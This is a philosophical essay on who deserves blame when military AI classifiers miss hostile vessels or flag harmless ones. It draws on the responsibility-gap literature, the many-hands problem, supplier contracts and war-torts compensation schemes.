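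The duties of command explain responsibility better than approval does, because a captain answers for the ship whether or not anyone asked for approval. If anyone in command also deserves blame, it must be for something earlier, such as choosing to rely on the machine's ranking of contacts.

Philosophers call this tracing, because it traces blame for a later act or omission back to an earlier choice. Holly Smith gives a medical example in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). A doctor treats a premature baby with too much oxygen and damages its eyes. A recent journal has warned against the treatment, but the doctor has not read it. The doctor does what seems best at the time, so any blame has to start with the earlier failure to read the journal.

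Relying on a ranking, unlike neglecting a journal, is often the right choice. Take the coastal station that tracks 10,000 contacts a month, 10 of them hostile. Suppose its officers have time to open 2,000 contacts and recognise every hostile vessel among them. If they choose at random, they will find about 2 of the 10. With the software at its lenient setting, they open about 209 flagged contacts and find 9. The commander was right to adopt the ranking, even if the tenth vessel attacks.

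However, the officers still have time to open about 1,790 more contacts. If they pick these at random from the unflagged ones, they have about an 18% chance of finding the tenth vessel. If the commander has told them to open only flagged contacts, they have no chance. The commander can deserve blame for taking away that chance without having any idea which vessel was hostile. The blame would be modest, since the tenth vessel would probably have escaped notice anyway, and the officer who followed the order deserves even less.

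The commander would deserve more blame only if they knew, or could have found out, something specific about the misses. Knowing that the software makes mistakes is not enough, because human lookouts make them too. It would matter much more if the commander had seen a warning like the bulletin about trawlers, or knew that the makers had tested the classifier only in clear weather. The commander can count how many contacts the watch leaves unopened, but has to get information about the classifier from the people who built or tested it.

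A commander has no good way to learn what a system misses if nobody monitors it in use, and that monitoring may not happen. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the GAO's survey of ten officials involved in building military AI, including tools for surveillance and for identifying targets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, although the Pentagon's guidelines encourage it. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so the answers may improve. The GAO's Alissa Czyz also said that the guidelines are a memo, not a department instruction.

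Under Filler's strict rule, a commander who cannot understand a system in its setting should not use it. Applied to missed alerts, the rule would forbid most surveillance software on a quiet sea, where hostile vessels are too rare for anyone to measure how many the software misses. Without the software, the station would go back to finding 2 in 10 hostile vessels. A more workable rule would require the commander to ask for the test results, find out how the tests differed from real conditions, and keep some officers checking unflagged contacts. A captain who has done this may still lose the command after four deaths, but would not deserve blame for them.

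### Keeping commanders' judgement in practice

Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, defend a version of the view that draws on Aristotle. For Aristotle, acting well takes practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and to deliberate well about it. People acquire it by practice, as they become brave by doing brave things. In the same way, an officer who accepts the software's ranking every night is practising deference to it.

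They warn of moral deskilling, the gradual loss of the ability to make moral judgements through lack of use. It can happen even if the software is more accurate than the officer and reduces bias. They also think it would be imprudent for officers to ignore useful software. They conclude that "the commander must decide", and that officers should train both with and without AI.

This version deals with missed alerts better than a rule about approvals does, because practical wisdom includes noticing things that nobody has pointed out. An experienced officer might open the contact labelled "fishing boat" because no one fishes that bank in February. But judgement takes time, and even the wisest officer cannot wonder about each of 140 contacts while also studying a harpoon. A commander who wants officers to use their judgement therefore has to give them fewer contacts or more colleagues.

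Ringquist and Thompson don't try to show that deskilling has already happened, and they decline to judge whether it affected Israeli officers in Gaza. Air France flight 447, another of Elish's cases, is a partial parallel. In 2009 ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had no training in flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots lacked a manual skill rather than a moral one, but the case shows how dangerous it is when people must suddenly do what a machine normally does for them.

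Preserving judgement can also lead to deaths if officers practise it on a real watch by setting aside software that detects more than they do. Exercises avoid most of that risk. They also prepare crews to work without the software when jamming or battle damage disables it, which is a stronger reason for the training than the officer's character alone.

The virtue view, too, tends to spread responsibility beyond the commander. An officer who learned to stand watch using only ranked lists had little chance to develop the judgement needed to spot the patrol boat, so the navy that trained the officer that way is at least partly at fault for the result. Ringquist and Thompson also extend responsibility to engineers. They imagine a runaway trolley whose track is chosen by an AI model, and conclude that the model's designer and the person who handed over the choice are both responsible for the deaths.

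## The view that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed

Suppose the engineers had tested the classifier carefully, the submarine's captain had asked for the test results and kept officers checking unflagged contacts, and the officer on watch had done the job well. The patrol boat could still have gone unnoticed and killed four sailors. Some philosophers think it would then be unfair to blame anyone who built or used the machine. They call this a responsibility gap, where someone seems to deserve blame for a harm but no one meets the conditions for being blamed.

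### The argument for a gap

Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the usual conditions for responsibility, which are control and knowledge. The operating manual determines who has control of an ordinary machine. It describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it takes on the responsibility. If the machine does something the manual rules out, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down a house with a normal candle is at fault, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes.

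A learning machine disrupts this arrangement because its behaviour keeps changing after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that learns from its own camera which ground is easy to cross, then drives into a hole. The operator gave no command to go there, and the programmer can say that the rover acted on what it had learned on Mars. Better programming would not remove such errors, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias adds that people often cannot supervise these machines, because the machines may have more information or work too fast. He also expects that society will not give up using them. He concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be responsible for them.

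Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, builds an argument against autonomous weapons on similar ground. He imagines an aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and argues roughly as follows:

1. A war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, especially those of civilians.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed the weapon's limits, or if it makes choices they could neither predict nor control.
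3. The commander is not responsible if the weapon really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders do not determine what it does.
4. The weapon is not responsible, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow defends the first premise by arguing that an army which kills people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin. He adds that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for the death and the reasons for it. He accepts that accidents happen in war and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible. An army could insist on blaming the commander anyway, but Sparrow thinks this would wrong the commander instead of the victims.

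### When the machine only flags

The third premise requires a weapon that chooses targets in a stronger sense than the submarine's classifier chooses labels. Sparrow grants that an officer who uses a merely unpredictable weapon accepts the risk and is responsible for what it hits, as with long-range artillery. He also accepts that human approval of each attack avoids the problem for now. But he thinks a version of it returns when a fighter pilot relies on software that marks other aircraft as friend or foe. He leaves open whether the pilot is still responsible if the software marks an aircraft wrongly.

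Matthias's premise about learning also weakens, because engineers can freeze a classifier before a navy installs it. But one of his examples, a system that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images, hardly depends on learning in use. Its makers made misses very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Matthias thinks they chose correctly and cannot be blamed for the false alarms if they made the system's limits clear. He considers having an expert check each diagnosis, but the system is meant for places without one, and if every machine came with an expert, he writes, "nobody would need the machine in the first place".

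A coastal station needs its software for much the same reason, since its officers cannot check every contact. They can check the few that the software flags, so an expert is available to catch false alerts, but no expert is available to check most of the rest. This makes Matthias's argument much weaker for false alerts but not for missed ones.

Sparrow's first premise fits missed alerts badly. The hostile crew killed the four sailors, so there is already someone to hold responsible for the deaths, but there may be nobody on the navy's side who deserves blame for failing to prevent them. Sparrow is concerned with what an army owes the people it kills, and his premise would apply directly to a different kind of miss, in which software fails to flag a family sheltering beside a target and an air force then bombs the target.

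### Unpredictable brilliance

A machine is most useful when it notices things that people cannot, but then people have trouble checking it. Simpson calls this property "unpredictable brilliance" in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone where expert commentators thought no good player would. The program estimated that a human would have played there one time in 10,000. Fan Hui, a champion who was judging the match, at first thought the move was bad, but later commentators thought it had won the game.

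Simpson, an Oxford philosopher, expects software to give military headquarters similar advice. It might recommend sending a tank into a town where commanders would normally send infantry, because it estimates that the streets are clear and that speed will decide who holds a bridge. A commander who follows only the advice she already agrees with gives up the system's main advantage. If she follows the surprising advice, she can rely only on the system's general record, because ordinary military reasoning counts against the plan. Training with the system helps, but only so far, because a real enemy adapts.

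Simpson argues that this moves responsibility away from commanders. The people who develop a system, buy it and approve it for operations are mainly responsible for establishing that it is reliable. A commander who uses it as directed is not to blame for a bad result, and any blame falls mainly on whoever authorised the system and regulates its use. He applies this to unsurprising advice too, so commanders would get neither praise for victories nor blame for defeats. He thinks commanders have a duty to follow the system's plans if their military knows that those plans achieve more at less risk to soldiers and civilians.

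Flags are usually easier to check than plans. Nobody can find out how a rejected plan would have gone, but an officer who gets a surprising flag can often point a camera at the boat. This takes time but does not make the flag less useful. However, a camera cannot check a flag based on something it cannot show, such as radio signals or a gradual change of route over several weeks. An officer who dismisses such a flag after seeing fishing nets on the boat may be relying on the weaker evidence.

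A surprisingly low rank is much harder to check, because it draws nobody's attention. Simpson's shift of responsibility also helps less here. The duty to follow the machine holds only if the military knows that the machine does better, and on a quiet sea nobody knows how many hostile boats it misses. The people who approved the machine may be as ignorant as the captain, but they had more time and power to find out, which is a good reason to question them first.

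### Four gaps

Matthias and Sparrow both write about "responsibility", but an organisation can lack one kind of it and have the others. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, separate four kinds:

- Culpability is blameworthiness for wrongdoing. A gap opens when everyone involved has a good excuse.
- Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's reasons to other people. A doctor who cannot tell a patient why a program led to a diagnosis falls short of it.
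- Public accountability is the duty of officials to explain and justify their conduct to a public forum. It suffers when the real discretion moves to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies, whose work is hard for outsiders to examine.
- Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals in future. People may not recognise this duty, or may lack the training or motivation to carry it out.

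The table applies these to the patrol boat contact that nobody opened and to the fishing boat that a helicopter attacked after an eight-second approval on a busy night.

| Kind of responsibility | Missed alert: the patrol boat | False alert: the fishing boat |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | There is a gap if the makers and the command took proper care and had no warning about this type of boat | There is probably no gap, because someone allowed attacks on boats that nobody had time to check |
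| Moral accountability | The officer can explain watching the whaler, but not why the software ranked the patrol boat low | The officer can cite the score of 91%, but not what produced it |
| Public accountability | An inquiry may find no record of the low score, since nobody acted on it | An inquiry can find the flag and the approval, but the supplier may keep the workings secret |
| Active responsibility | Perhaps nobody had the job of looking for misses | The officer had the job of checking, but not the time |

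A navy could close the lower three gaps for the patrol boat without finding anyone guilty, for instance by storing the scores of unflagged contacts and telling one officer to sample them. This would also narrow the culpability gap, because that officer could be blamed if they never took a sample and another hostile boat got through. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci similarly argue that a properly trained commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system can be culpable for unlawful deaths that follow. They also argue that the culpability gap predates learning machines, since large bureaucracies already cause harms that many people contribute to and nobody is clearly at fault for.

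### The reply from control

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that the commander has control after all. A commander may not control which person an autonomous weapon harms, but does control whether it exposes people to a risk of harm. Himmelreich offers a test. A commander controls an outcome if there is some order such that

- if the commander gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
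- if the commander did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

The outcome can be a broad one, such as "the weapon hits either an enemy or a bystander".

Matthias would say that this is not enough. He argues that even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, the figure does not rule out errors, so it does not help settle who is responsible for one. Himmelreich's position is more convincing. Drunk drivers do not control whether they hit anyone and do not know whom they might hit, but they are to blame for the risk they create.

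The fishing boat case easily meets Himmelreich's test. The commander's standing order exposed every flagged boat to the risk of a helicopter attack, and none would have faced that risk without the order. The commander therefore controlled the risk to the fishermen, whatever score the software gave their boat.

Himmelreich limits his claim to commanders who can choose between deploying a weapon, which carries a risk of harm, and not deploying it, which doesn't. The patrol boat captain faces a risk either way. A captain who switches the software off will miss more hostile boats, so using it did not create the risk.

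The coastal station's commander does control whether an unflagged contact has an 18% chance of being opened, because forbidding random checks removes that chance. On Himmelreich's view, the commander is responsible for removing it, which is much less than being responsible for the whole attack. Himmelreich also says that control is only part of what makes someone responsible, and that being responsible may mean having to answer for an outcome without deserving blame for it.

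### Replies that deny the gap

A paper from HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague, accepts that autonomous weapons may leave a legal gap but denies that they leave a moral one. It holds that if using these weapons has unpredictable results, the politicians and commanders who knew this or should have known it are responsible. This is a good answer to leaders who plead surprise when an unreliable system fails. It doesn't show that leaders did wrong in the patrol boat's case, where they knew only that the software, like human lookouts, would miss some boats.

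Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that holding someone or something responsible is a flexible practice that takes several forms and can extend to new technologies. After the attack, a navy could demand an explanation of the low score, correct the classifier or withdraw it from service. These are sensible responses to a missed contact, but they don't close Matthias's gap in blame, because nobody thinks the classifier feels guilty or deserves to suffer. The disagreement is partly about how much the word "responsibility" should cover.

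Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest filling the gap by agreement, with a person of sufficiently high standing accepting "blank check" responsibility for whatever an autonomous machine does. An admiral who signed for the submarine's software would have to face the sailors' families, and would have a strong reason to ask about its test results before signing. But the signature, like a government's decree, would make the admiral accountable without making them blameworthy.

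### The reply that some harm is blameless

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept that sometimes nobody is to blame and argue that this can be acceptable. They compare a weapon to a bridge, which engineers build to a required standard of reliability. The engineers are to blame if the bridge collapses because they put too much sand in the concrete, but nobody is to blame if a once-in-300-years flood sweeps it away and building for such floods would have wasted money needed elsewhere. Any deaths in the flood are still tragic, even though everyone did what morality required.

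Simpson and Müller set two conditions for autonomous weapons. An army with the weapons must pose less risk to civilians than an army without them, and the risk must be as low as is technically feasible. Fewer deaths in total would not be enough. In an example from the philosopher James Lenman, 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk and leaves 20 expected deaths. Another leaves 11 but multiplies the risk by five for a million people. Simpson and Müller reject the second policy because nobody could justify it to that million. They would accept a policy that lowered everyone's risk by unequal amounts if no equal policy were available.

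If the same conditions protect sailors from blame, the coastal station's software meets the first, since officers miss far fewer hostile boats with it. Whether it meets the second depends on how the watch uses its spare time. Random checks of unflagged contacts would reduce the average from 1 miss a month to about 0.8. A commander who forbids these checks leaves the risk higher than it has to be, so a miss that a check might have caught is not clearly blameless.

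The fishing boat case fits less well. If the station lowers its threshold to protect sailors, helicopters may attack some of the extra harmless boats that the software flags. Even if fewer people die overall, fishermen with broken lights may be in more danger than before the station had the software. This resembles the policy that sacrifices the million. Simpson states in the later chapter that autonomous weapons must not reduce the risk to an army's own forces by raising it for people who are not liable to be killed. A false alert can therefore be blameworthy even when the software saves lives on balance.

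Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that the difficult part is deciding what counts as reasonable care with AI, and that Simpson and Müller risk leaving this to engineers. Experts may honestly believe they did all anyone could expect, while a well-informed outsider disagrees. For this reason, courts dealing with medical negligence have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions.

For missed alerts, it may also be impossible to tell whether the software met its standard. Simpson and Müller point out that one patient hallucinating after taking a malaria drug proves nothing about the drug until someone counts the others. Suppose a navy requires software that misses no more than 10% of hostile boats, and its submarines meet one such boat a year. A single miss is only three times as likely from software that misses 30% of hostile boats as from software that misses 10%. After four deaths,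 the navy would not know whether the software was bad or it had been unlucky, so it should not announce that nobody was at fault.

### Whether a gap is bad, and for whom

Himmelreich hesitates to call responsibility gaps bad in themselves. By his definition, a gap exists when something that can act but lacks moral agency does harm, nobody is responsible, and a person who had done the same would have been responsible. He notes that harm done by animals also fits this definition. A bear that kills a hiker may leave a gap, but it would be odd to think that the gap makes the death worse. If everyone connected with a machine took proper care, it is true that nobody is to blame. Whether the absence of blame does further harm depends on how people respond.

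Much of what Sparrow says the families of the dead are owed does not depend on finding a culprit. A navy can tell them what happened and why it relied on the software, and it can pay compensation. Filler, drawing on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, holds that those who use violence to prevent a greater evil remain responsible for the "moral remainder" that follows. A captain can acknowledge that burden to the families without admitting fault. The families may still want someone to be angry with, and the fishermen's families, unlike the sailors', have no attackers to be angry with, only the people who ran the station.

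Operators suffer when others close the responsibility gap by using them as "moral crumple zones", people blamed for failures they had little control over. Devitt (2022) calls such operators "cooked apples", good soldiers whom their own military has put in an untenable position, unlike "bad apples", who commit war crimes. They may become detached from their work or suffer moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they believe was wrong.

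A gap in responsibility is most dangerous to the public when leaders can predict it. If they know that nobody will be blamed for a missed boat, they have less reason to pay for better tests or a second officer on watch. They might even prefer a system that leaves no evidence of its misses. The people who buy such a system for a navy have chosen not to find out what it gets wrong, and they made that choice with the control and knowledge that blame requires.

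## The view that designers, suppliers and the state share responsibility

A navy inquiry into the four deaths on the submarine could look beyond the officer on watch to everyone whose choices shaped what was on the screen. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) recommends this wider approach for autonomous weapon systems (AWS). It argues that AWS mistakes will probably come from a series of linked human and mechanical errors, so accountability has to cover the whole system of people and machines.

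### Following the missed alert back

The supplier's engineers chose the training images. They might have had 4,000 pictures of trawlers but only 60 of this class of patrol boat, nearly all showing it in harbour with its gun uncovered. They controlled the mix and could have asked for more pictures. They could also have foreseen that the classifier would confuse small patrol boats with fishing boats, though not where or when. Khachatryan argues that the legal duty to distinguish civilians from military targets already applies at this stage, because software trained on biased or outdated data may mistake a school for an ammunition depot. Such data can also cause a classifier to mistake a warship for a trawler.

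The officer in the navy's procurement office who chose the threshold had the clearest forecast of how many hostile boats the software would miss, but the choice probably made no difference to this attack. The classifier put the probability that the boat was a fishing boat at 90%, so the software would not have flagged it at any threshold that a crew could work with. A person can set a threshold recklessly without contributing to a particular miss.

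The display's designers put low-ranked contacts in small type, with no second label. They knew that busy officers would rarely look at these contacts, because a ranking is meant to save them from having to. They could have made the screen show one low-ranked contact at random every few minutes.

Fleet headquarters cut the watch from two officers to one when the software arrived. Saving staff is a common reason to buy such software. *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, a British training case produced with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, describes a hypothetical system that would free up several staff officers' posts. Headquarters could foresee that while a lone officer studied one vessel, nobody would be watching the others. It could also foresee lapses of attention because, as Devitt points out, researchers have known since the 1940s that radar operators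 miss more signals the longer they keep watch.

The squadron commander set the pace by ordering the submarine to survey a crowded strait in one night. The commander may have been under pressure too, but could see that most contacts would get a glance at best.

Suppose better training images would have given the crew a 40% chance of noticing the patrol boat, the random display 10%, a second officer 30% and a slower survey 20%. The people who made these four choices can each truthfully tell the inquiry that the boat would probably have got through even if they alone had chosen better. Yet if the chances are independent, all four changes together would have given the crew about a 70% chance of noticing it.

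### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejects simply blaming whoever is at the top, who may have had little to do with it, and blaming only the organisation, because that excuses every member. He would judge each official by what that person did or failed to do, and then ask whether ignorance or compulsion is an excuse. Failing to foresee a particular mistake does not excuse officials who should have realised that mistakes of that kind were likely.

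By this standard, never having heard of this boat does not excuse the engineers, because they knew about the 60 pictures. If they reported the shortage and a manager told them to carry on, the manager bears most of the blame.

Thompson's method still requires someone to have done something wrong. In *Faultless Responsibility* (2016), the philosopher Luciano Floridi considers harms that result from many small actions, none wrong by itself. He proposes starting from the harm, identifying the network of agents who caused it, and holding each of them fully responsible by default, whatever they intended. Agents can avoid responsibility by showing that they had no part in the harm. Everyone has to know the rule in advance, so that they have a reason to watch one another. Floridi wants the network to keep changing until it stops producing the harm, and he separates this from punishing anyone.

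This rule works well for deciding who has to help fix the submarine's software, but it would be a very poor way to decide whom to court-martial. The navy would also have to limit the network to people with a role in building or running the watch, because the whaler helped to cause the deaths by holding the officer's attention but has no duty to improve the navy's display.

The white paper *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* summarises principles by the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo that allow "a linear or radial approach" to tracing unwanted consequences. Roughly, a linear approach follows a chain of command or production to find who decided what at each link. A radial approach starts from the harm and works outwards to everyone in the network, as Floridi's approach does. The linear approach suits the case of the fishing boat,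 because a flag led to an approval and then to the helicopter's attack, but it suits the case of the patrol boat poorly, because nobody made any decision about that boat.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven ask for less than Floridi does. Their "tracing condition", from *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), requires that at least one person involved in designing or using a system can understand what it does, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Holly Smith's doctor was to blame because of the doctor's own earlier failure to read a journal, but under the tracing condition the responsible person can be someone other than the one who acted, such as an engineer.

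Only one person needs to meet the condition, but in the submarine case perhaps nobody does. The engineers who understand the classifier have never stood a watch, and the captain, who knows the strait, has never heard about the 60 pictures. The navy could fix this before the patrol by sending an engineer to sea or giving the captain test results for each class of vessel. If it does neither, then on this account the system is not under meaningful human control, even with an officer at the screen.

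### Whether shared responsibility becomes nobody's

An obvious objection is that sharing responsibility this widely leaves nobody accountable. The engineers can blame headquarters, headquarters can blame the designers, and the inquiry can end with lessons but no consequences for anyone. The British training case calls accountability "a shared responsibility". It makes the developer responsible for the system's accuracy and ethical integrity, the armed forces for training and guidelines, and commanders "ultimately accountable" for their actions. This allocation is sensible, but a developer may employ 300 people, and the case does not specify which of them has to answer.

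A person's blame does not shrink just because others are also to blame. If two guards both fall asleep, neither is half as guilty because the other slept too. The objection would be decisive if blame were a fixed quantity, since adding five people to a group of five would then halve everyone's share. Compensation, however, is a fixed sum that the families should receive only once. Many legal systems handle this through joint and several liability, which lets a claimant recover the whole sum from any one wrongdoer and leaves the wrongdoers to divide the cost among themselves.

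Giving several people the same full duty can make each of them less careful. Suppose two officers each check the unflagged contacts, and their misses are independent. If each notices 80% of the hostile contacts, together they notice 96%. But if each relaxes because the other is also checking, and notices only 50%, together they notice 75%, which is less than the 80% that one attentive officer would notice alone.

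It is safer to give each person a different duty and hold them fully responsible for it. One named engineer would have to tell the navy which vessels are scarce in the training data, and one named officer at headquarters would have to justify the size of the watch. Somebody also has to examine how the choices combine. In the example, nobody was able to see, or assigned to find out, that four modest improvements added up to a 70% chance of saving the crew.

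### Good people in bad systems

Militaries often attribute wrongful deaths to individuals, either "bad apples" or what Devitt calls "mad apples", who have lost the ability to make sound decisions in war. Devitt's idea that an organisation can "cook" its good soldiers draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who distinguishes accidents from systemic deaths, which result from an organisation's rules, procedures and training. Crawford thinks that officials too often describe systemic deaths as accidents. Missed alerts can be misdescribed in the same way. One missed patrol boat may be an accident, but if the software has already missed ten boats of the same class and the navy has changed nothing, the eleventh miss is systemic.

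Devitt's main example is a civilian case from 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software kept reclassifying her and did not recognise her as a pedestrian. Uber had made the safety settings less sensitive because frequent alerts distracted the test drivers, and it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The remaining operator was looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, so Devitt's statement that a judge found the operator solely liable is not quite accurate.

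The operator could have put the phone away and deserved some blame for not doing so. But Uber chose the settings and the staffing, and anyone who knew the research on attention could have predicted that a person alone in a car that rarely makes mistakes would stop watching the road.

Devitt wants militaries to look for such situations before anyone dies. Researchers already use an interview technique, the critical decision method, to take someone back through a past decision step by step. Devitt adds questions about when the person felt responsible, when that feeling stopped, and what changed it. She also includes questions about when the person felt free to use their own judgement, and whether they had the necessary skills and knowledge. The answers might show that officers stop feeling responsible for a contact as soon as the software has ranked it.

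They would not show who *is* responsible, since people can feel too little responsibility or too much. The questions also concern decision points, and the submarine's officer never reached a decision point about the patrol boat. An interviewer would probably learn more by asking the engineer about the 60 pictures, or by asking headquarters when it last thought about the watch it had halved. Devitt proposes the questions but does not report testing them.

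### What a supplier's contract can settle

Palantir says that the users of its software are responsible for selecting and approving targets, and a supplier can write that division of work into a contract. Such a contract can settle much of the question of responsibility between a supplier and a navy. Suppose the contract leaves winter testing to the navy, the supplier provides everything the tests require, and the navy has people who can run them. If the navy skips the tests and the classifier fails in winter, the navy is mainly to blame.

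A contract settles much less about who is responsible when the supplier knows something that the navy does not. The US Supreme Court recognised this in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father blamed an escape hatch that opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The court ruled that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers known to the supplier but not to the government.

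Morally, a supplier's duty to warn should also include looking for the dangers it is best placed to find. Otherwise, a supplier could best avoid blame by testing as little as possible. *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations* suggests that developers who neglect robust testing or representative data could be ethically, and perhaps legally, liable for preventable mistakes.

A contract also binds only its parties, and neither the fishermen nor the sailors had a say in the terms. A navy can promise to cover any claims against its supplier, but it cannot release the supplier from its duties to the people the product endangers. If the supplier learns that officers approve attacks after eight seconds, it cannot excuse itself by pointing to a clause that commits them to checking every flag. It should object or change the product, and if that fails, stop supplying it.

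The people who use the software seldom read the contract. Suppose the contract specifies 95% accuracy on 20 listed classes of warship, and a patrol boat belongs to none of them. The supplier has delivered what it sold, but an officer takes the absence of a flag to mean the boat is harmless. Responsibility for that misunderstanding depends on who created the expectation and who could have corrected it. The supplier is at fault if its demonstration showed the software catching every hostile boat, and the navy is at fault if it oversold the system to its own crews.

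Advertising can add to the confusion. Devitt examined a 2023 promotional video for Palantir's AI platform, which emphasised the platform's guardrails and its secure record of what operators and the AI do. The video and related documents gave no clear guidance on how operators could verify the language model's output. A supplier that insists its users are responsible should give them that guidance.

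Officers also form expectations from experience. Suppose that for a year the software has flagged every boat that stopped near the submarine. The supplier then removes this flag in an update, which the contract permits, to reduce false alerts. The only notice is on page 40 of a document sent to the procurement office, so officers still assume that no flag means no stopped boats. The supplier has kept to its contract, but it could easily have foreseen this and should have told the crews. But if the screen states plainly that the software cannot recognise small patrol boats, an officer who expects it to do so has little reason to complain.

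### Making the state pay

A state can pay compensation whether or not it can deserve blame. Some philosophers doubt that an organisation can deserve blame, since it cannot feel guilt. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) proposed that states pay for serious violations of the law of war by their autonomous weapons, even when nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation. In peacetime, some lawful but risky activities, such as keeping a dangerous animal, already carry strict liability, meaning the claimant does not have to prove fault.

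Crootof argues that criminal law is for conduct that a society wants to stop, while tort law can regulate conduct that is useful but dangerous. Making negligence a war crime would make nearly every commander a criminal and discredit the law. But a civil rule that required proof of negligence would leave most victims without compensation, because it is nearly impossible to show whose carelessness led an unpredictable weapon to attack the wrong people. Crootof would therefore hold the state strictly liable, with no need to prove negligence, because it develops or buys the weapon, decides where to use it and can afford to pay. Strict liability would also give the state a reason to use the weapon less often, as well as more carefully.

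She adds that states may be more willing to pay than to accept moral blame. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of people killed when an American warship shot down Iran Air flight 655, but never admitted fault.

The fishermen's families would probably get nothing under the 2016 proposal, because a person approved the attack and a reasonable mistake may not violate the law of war. In *The Case for War Torts*, Crootof (2022) proposes that states also compensate civilians for lawful and accidental harm in armed conflicts. That would cover the fishermen if the station was taking part in an armed conflict. It would not help the sailors' families, because the sailors were not civilians and the enemy killed them. War torts are therefore mostly a remedy for false alerts, although the wider version would also cover a family that software failed to detect beside a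 target.

Abraham, in *Frameworks for Accountability*, objects that paying for lawful harm blurs the difference between harms that the law of war permits and wrongs that it forbids, for which states already owe each other reparation. Crootof has suggested running a no-fault compensation scheme alongside a court that deals with fault, and Abraham accepts that this would ease some of the concerns. Donilon, Hathaway and Squires (2026), in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians*, propose that states compensate any civilian harmed by their military operations, under a scheme based on one that the US Congress created for military contractors during the Second World War.

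Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, prefer to hold individuals criminally responsible. They discuss decision-support systems such as Lavender, and propose that courts adapt the rules on commanders and accomplices by treating software as a "digital subordinate" or "digital co-perpetrator". This would preserve the stigma of a conviction, which a payment lacks. But if a court still has to establish what the commander knew or should have known, the proposal will not make the hardest cases of missed and false alerts easier to decide.

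Secrecy is a reason both for and against strict liability. Families would not have to prove negligence, so they would not need access to classified software, though they would still have to show whose attack killed their relatives. But a state could pay quickly and never explain what went wrong, leaving the fault uncorrected. An opinion piece in Responsible Statecraft therefore calls for independent investigators with binding access, as in civil aviation, and for states to disclose their algorithms in reviews after a strike. Crootof suggests that claimants could choose between a quick payment and a lawsuit that might establish what happened.

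It is also uncertain whether paying compensation would make states more careful. Ronen, in *Avoid or compensate?*, calls compensation for lawful harm morally laudable but expects it to disrupt the balance of interests in the law of war. If a state owes the same sum for lawful and unlawful attacks, for instance, the payment gives it no extra reason to obey the law. *Compensation for civilian casualties in armed conflicts and theory of liability* (2010) reports that, on an economic analysis, compensation has a minimal effect on the level of risk. Past payments have been small. According to a newspaper report that Crootof cites, the United States paid about $32 million to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and the spring of 2007, a tiny fraction of what those wars cost.

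A larger payment could change where a state sets its threshold. Suppose the coastal station's managers consider only costs to the state, and put these at 400 for missing an attacker and 1 for the fuel and ammunition used in a mistaken attack. By the cost rule, they should attack any boat with more than a 1 in 401 chance of being hostile. If the state also owes the fishermen's families 9 for each mistaken attack, the threshold rises to 1 in 41. A payment of 0.1 would raise it only to about 1 in 365. Whoever sets the payment therefore also decides how much the fishermen's lives count against the sailors', and strict liability provides no way of working that out.

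## Rival rules for weighing the mission against harm to bystanders

Guards at a military camp may have less than a minute to decide whether to fire, so their commander has to settle beforehand how much bystanders' lives count against soldiers' lives. In the camp scenario from *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*, the software simultaneously flags the group of children, whom it cannot yet tell from people running or digging, and a vehicle driving fast to the south. It puts the guards on standby and reports that it needs more information, so the officer points a zoom camera at each contact. Meanwhile the vehicle turns onto the road to the camp, and the close-up shows that it is a truck carrying armed people. The software recommends asking the local police to lead the children away and suggests stronger measures against the truck.

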